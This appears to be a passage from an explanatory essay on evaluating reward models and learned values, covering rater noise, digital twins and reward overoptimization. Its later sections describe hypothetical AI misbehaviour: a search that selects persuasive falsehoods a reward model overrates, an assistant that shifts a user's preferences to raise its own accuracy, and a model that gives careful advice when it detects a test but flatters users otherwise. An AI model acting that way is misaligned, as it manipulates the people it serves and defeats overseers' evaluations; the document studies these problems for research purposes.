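Noise in people's answers can put a low ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy. In a simulation for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large model's scores in place of human preferences and generated 300,000 comparisons from them. Adding the usual kind of random variation reversed 33.6 percent of the comparisons, so even a reward model that knew every true score would match only 66.4 percent of the noisy answers. By the same reasoning that links test-retest agreement to the ceiling, two simulated raters with the same values would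 agree between 55 and 66 percent of the time. A developer who saw 66 percent accuracy and didn't know about the noise might reject a perfect model.

Human raters also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 60 percent of raters like blunt feedback on their writing and 40 percent like gentle feedback. A reward model that gives each answer one score for everybody can match at most 60 percent of their ratings, and only by being wrong about everyone in the minority. Asking each rater the same questions again would reveal this. If raters agree with themselves 90 percent of the time but with each other only 55 percent, most of the disagreement comes from differences between people, and a personal model could predict much better.

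Inconsistency can help show how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. If she picks one answer over another 95 times in 100, she probably sees a bigger difference than if she picks it 60 times. Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons can reveal more about rewards than perfectly consistent ones, which show only the order. But this works only if her mistakes become rarer as the difference grows, in the way the formula assumes. If a tired rater always picks the longer answer, her choices are consistent but reveal nothing about how much better it is.

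Testing a reward model against hidden ratings can't expose an error that all the raters share. If they are all impressed by confident but false medical advice, a model that learns to favor it will score well, like the programs that predicted Swiss respondents' mistaken wishes for CPR. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that comparisons determine differences in reward only for the kinds of outputs that raters compared. A model's high score on ordinary emails is therefore weak evidence that it would judge a plan for a water supply correctly.

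### Planted values

Researchers can avoid needing a real person to confirm the answer by inventing a person whose values they know, as Cheng's team did with synthetic patients. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one large reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it instead of human raters to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models on the results. They could then check any response against the gold model's score at almost no cost, whereas human raters would have been expensive.

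The smaller models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, whatever their size. Above that number, all of them improved with more data. No patient will make 2,000 treatment choices for a P4 to learn from, so a P4 would have to start with a good model of what people generally want. GPT-4 had that advantage with the synthetic patients and needed only about ten examples.

Like synthetic patients, planted values can show whether a method works at all, but not whether it would work on real people. Real people's mistakes are often systematic, whereas Gao and colleagues' gold model never made a mistake and the mistakes in Aouad and colleagues' later simulation were random.

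Researchers could make the test harder by giving the simulated person a bad habit as well as a set of values. For example, they could simulate the Tom who would rather eat salad but eats burgers on impulse. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated bad choices mislead methods that treat all mistakes as random. As Tom kept eating burgers, such a method would assign a higher and higher probability to his preferring them. A method that passed this test would still need to be tested on a habit its designers had not thought of.

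### Simulated individuals scored against real ones

A digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular real person would, using that person's earlier answers. Twins are the closest thing to a P4 that researchers have tested at scale. Park and colleagues' simulations of Americans were an early example, but the interviews behind them are not public. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides a dataset that anyone can use. Over four rounds, 2,058 Americans answered about 500 questions on their personality, abilities, finances and choices in almost two and a half hours. The last round repeated some of the questions after at least two weeks.

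The twins were 71.7 percent accurate on questions that the researchers had hidden from them, or 88 percent as accurate as the participants' own repeated answers, which scored 81.7 percent. But the measure gives partial credit for near misses, so random answers scored 59.2 percent. The twins covered 56 percent of the distance between random answers and the participants' own consistency (12.5 of 22.5 points).

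Average accuracy also hid some large errors. One question described a flu that kills 10 percent of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but itself kills 5 percent. About 45 percent of participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of their twins. As predictions of what these people would say, the twins' answers were badly wrong. Nobody asked the participants to think the question through, so we don't know whether the twins were closer to what they would choose if they did. The twins might have been, since people often judge harm from an action more severely than harm from doing nothing, but their answers may instead have reflected a general approval of vaccines. Toubia and colleagues ask whether a twin should copy people's departures from rational choice or be an improved version of the person.

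Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the twins a harder test. They invited the same participants to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. This is the study, mentioned earlier, in which full records barely improved accuracy over demographic facts. Even a model that knew nothing about the person did almost as well:

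| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The correlation measures how well a model predicts which people will give higher answers than others. The full record improved it, though not by much. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while one given their full records might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point on average, but only the second identifies which person feels less in control. That may not be enough for a treatment decision. A family needs to know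 whether S would refuse, and learning that she would be more inclined to refuse than her sister doesn't help them.

Newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem. The best correlation the researchers got with any set-up was 0.23. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. This counts against using them to represent absent people, many of whom belong to groups for which the twins are less accurate.

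*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 members of a long-running German survey and tested them on 183 hidden questions. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent and the best correlation was 0.59, almost three times the American figure. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The German twins had up to several hundred answers from the same survey, which covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, and one answer about a person's job can reveal a lot about another. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, which is closer to predicting an unfamiliar treatment choice from someone's emails.

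The German accuracy score also gives partial credit, so it doesn't mean that the twins matched 78.8 percent of answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that tests of twins mainly measure how well the twins reproduce answers withheld from them. Those tests leave open whether a twin's information about a person is strong and stable enough to replace asking people. On the present evidence, a developer could use twins to find questions worth asking real people, but not to stand in for a particular person who can't answer.

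### When a system searches for the highest score

The medical methods have carried over fairly well so far, but they fit less well when an AI system uses the learned values to choose among a huge number of possible outputs. A predictor for S estimates whether she would accept or refuse tube feeding. If it is right for about 80 percent of similar patients, its advice will be right about 80 percent of the time. We can't conclude the same about a system that searches for the highest-scoring output, because the search tends to find outputs that the reward model scores too high.

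Suppose that 99 percent of the answers a language model writes are ordinary, and the reward model scores them perfectly, with none above 8 out of 10. The other 1 percent contain a persuasive falsehood and deserve a 2, but the reward model gives them a 10. Its average error is only 0.08 points. That accuracy stays the same however many answers the language model writes, but the chance of keeping a bad one rises if the system keeps the answer with the highest score. The chance is 1 percent with one answer and 63 percent with 100, and with 1,000 a bad answer is almost certain.

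Gao and colleagues measured this effect with their planted values. As they optimized harder against a learned reward model, the gold score first rose and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When the system kept the best of *n* answers, the gold score closely followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

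Here *d* measures how far the search moves the system from its original behavior, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, it changes like this:

| Answers to choose from | Gain in true score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

Random errors alone would not produce the fall. If a learned score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the two have equal variance, then on average half of any apparent gain is real, so more searching never makes the result worse. Since Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, their reward models' errors must have followed a different pattern, perhaps like that of the persuasive falsehoods above.

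Developers often try to limit the damage by penalizing the system for moving too far from its original behavior. In this experiment, the penalty worked no better than stopping the training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that skip the separate reward model and train a language model directly on people's comparisons, although it used another language model's judgments in place of the truth.

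More data improves reward models, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best true score each could deliver. In their theory, the gain can grow no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, 500 times as much data would raise the gain by only 40 percent. For the smallest reward model, growth with the plain logarithm fitted the results about as well, but the results clearly ruled out growth in proportion to the amount of data or its square root. The theory also implies that developers should limit how hard they optimize according to how many comparisons they have.

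Developers should therefore test a reward model on the answers that the search selects, as well as on a random sample. In the example above, a rater who checked 50 random answers would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no bad ones, but if each of the 50 were the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, almost all of them would be bad. This test still requires raters who can recognize falsehoods persuasive enough to get a high score from the reward model.

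A medical predictor would have the same problem if a hospital used it to search through thousands of possible care plans, or thousands of ways to describe a plan to the family. The search could select one that the predictor overrated and S would have hated.

### When a system changes the people it serves

What S wanted before her heart stopped is hard to discover, but nothing anyone says to her now can change it. An AI system that talks to someone every day, however, can change that person's values, and so change the answer researchers use to score the system.

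Suppose an assistant recommends articles to Ruth. In January she picks politics over science 60 percent of the time. The assistant always predicts politics, so its accuracy is 60 percent. It then fills her page with alarming political stories, and by June she picks politics 90 percent of the time. The assistant's accuracy has risen to 90 percent, although it still makes the same prediction and has learned nothing about her.

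Researchers can detect such a change by recording people's preferences before they start using a system and withholding it from a similar group. If the group without access still picks politics 60 percent of the time in June, the assistant probably caused the shift. Scoring the assistant's June predictions against Ruth's January preferences would remove its reward for changing her, but would also penalize it for correctly predicting a change she made for good reasons. Evaluators again have to choose which preferences to use as the target, and here the system being scored has helped create the June ones.

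Saying which influences are wrong is harder, because a good teacher also changes what people want to read. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system manipulates a person when it pushes her into situations where she chooses badly by her own values. That seems right for Tom if he would rather eat salad and his assistant shows him pictures of burgers at ten in the evening. If he prefers burgers, the same pictures are a helpful reminder. To apply the definition, a researcher has to know what Tom values, and she can't learn that from his orders.

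A system might also behave differently when researchers are testing it, whereas a PPP gives the same prediction from the same facts in a study and in a hospital. Alexander and Kling compare this problem to consequentiality in surveys, where people answer differently if they think nothing depends on their answers. A language model that recognizes a test may give careful, neutral advice there but flatter the same person in ordinary use. Researchers could check for this by comparing its advice in tests with its advice to real users on the same questions. If the two differ, only the advice to real users shows how the system affects people.
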